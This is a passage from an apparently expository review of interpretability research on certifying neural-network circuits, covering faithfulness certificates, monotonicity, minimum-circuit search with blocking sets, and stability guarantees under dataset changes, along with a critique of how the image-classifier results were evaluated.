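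| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits met the condition, as certification guarantees, and they had only about one to three more components than the circuits found by sampling. The sampled searches took less than a third of a second on average, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra time it takes.

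A second certificate deals with the choice of ablation by keeping the inputs fixed and letting the components outside the circuit take any combination of values that some input in a given region could produce. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. The certified search took an average of up to 90 minutes, depending on the dataset.

### From certificates to minimum circuits

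Hadad and colleagues also prove that a simple search that removes one component at a time returns a truly minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The four-node network lacks this property, since v₁ is faithful alone but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Negative name movers could also break monotonicity in GPT-2 small.

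Requiring both certificates at once guarantees monotonicity if the region for the replacement values includes the region for the inputs and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. A circuit that works with every permitted value outside it will still work when one more component computes its own value. But the condition on mixtures is strong, because the activations of one layer normally constrain those of the next.

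With monotonicity, one can also look for a minimum circuit without trying every subgraph. Suppose a network computes (A OR B) AND C. Every working circuit needs C and at least one of A and B. The sets {C} and {A, B} are therefore "blocking sets", meaning that a circuit cannot work if it leaves out every member of either set. The smallest sets that overlap with every blocking set are {A, C} and {B, C}, and each is a minimum circuit.

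In practice, the algorithm lists only small blocking sets. With sets of one node, it finds {C}, so a working circuit has at least one node. With sets of up to two, it also finds {A, B}, which raises the bound to two. Hadad and colleagues used sets of up to three components. In some runs, a certified circuit was the same size as the bound, which proves it minimum if monotonicity holds. The general problem is NP-hard, but particular cases can still be solvable.

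These results apply to small image classifiers. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and small continuous changes to an image have no direct equivalent in the words of a prompt. The certificates hold only for the chosen regions and tolerance. Two different circuits could both be certified for the same network without establishing what the parts of either one compute.

### Certifying that the search returns the same components

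*Certified Circuits* addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled the data. It keeps the model and search method fixed and examines whether a component would stay in the circuit after up to r changes to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if the component would appear in more than a share τ of such runs, excludes it if it would be absent from more than τ, and otherwise abstains. Statistical tests on the counts give 99.9% confidence in these decisions. The final circuit omits components on which the method abstains.

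The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone changes r examples, a random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and the search then sees the same data as before. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which gives

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For IOI in GPT-2 small, τ was 0.9 and p was 0.95, so r is 9.

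*Certified Circuits* proves that a component certified as in or out of the circuit will not lose the majority vote for that decision. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit provably remains unchanged. After nine changes, a component that appeared in 90% of runs could appear in only 53%. It would keep its majority but fall below τ, so the method would abstain and leave it out. A component on which the method originally abstained could also rise above τ and enter the circuit.

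This approach works on much larger models than verification does, because it treats the search as a black box. The experiments on image classifiers cover ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16, with a guarantee against one change in the main tests. Those on GPT-2 small cover all 32,491 edges, with guarantees against 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. Reusing scores between runs kept certification on ResNet-101 to about 2.4 times the duration of a single search. On IOI, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges (about 4,200, still far too many to read), compared with 30% for EAP-IG alone.

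The largest guarantees require deleting 99% of the examples, which leaves one prompt per run on average. If deletions are independent, about 37% of runs would have no prompts. A search that barely depends on its data is easy to certify, and one that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would pass for any r. A stable circuit therefore still needs separate evidence of faithfulness.

For the image classifiers, that evidence is weak. On ImageNet, the certified circuits for individual classes had an average accuracy of 95%, compared with 78% for the full ResNet-101. On a set of difficult images, the circuits scored 94% and the full model scored 7%. *Certified Circuits* presents this as better generalisation, but it tested each circuit only on images of that circuit's own class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would therefore get a perfect score on the crocodile class. Testing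 the circuits on images of other classes would show how much of the gain comes from a bias towards their own class. Even a real gain would count against the circuits' faithfulness, because it would mean they behave differently from the full model.
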